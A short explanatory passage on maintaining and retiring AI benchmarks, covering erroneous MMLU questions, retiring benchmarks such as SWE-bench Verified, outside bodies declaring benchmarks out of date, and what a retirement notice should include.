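A designer can often fix unbalanced or leaked questions by replacing them in a new version. With wrong answers, the remedy depends on how many there are. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a study of MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, which found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed but estimated that about 6.5% of all the questions had errors. In a case like that, the designer can withdraw one subject and correct the rest.

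If the task is no longer useful, correcting the questions won't help, and the designer should normally retire the benchmark. Several smaller problems together can also justify giving up a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

The people best placed to retire a benchmark often have reasons to keep it. A company gains little by abandoning a test on which its model ranks first, and the designers may want to protect their earlier work. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore let government bodies, industry groups and other outsiders declare a benchmark out of date, provided the designers can appeal. Some benchmarks no longer have a maintainer, so an outsider may be the only one who can declare them out of date.

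A retirement notice should give the reasons, explain how to interpret old scores and name a replacement if there is one. The designers should post it wherever they announced the benchmark, because otherwise people will keep using the benchmark. They should also archive the tasks and scoring code so that researchers can still check past results.
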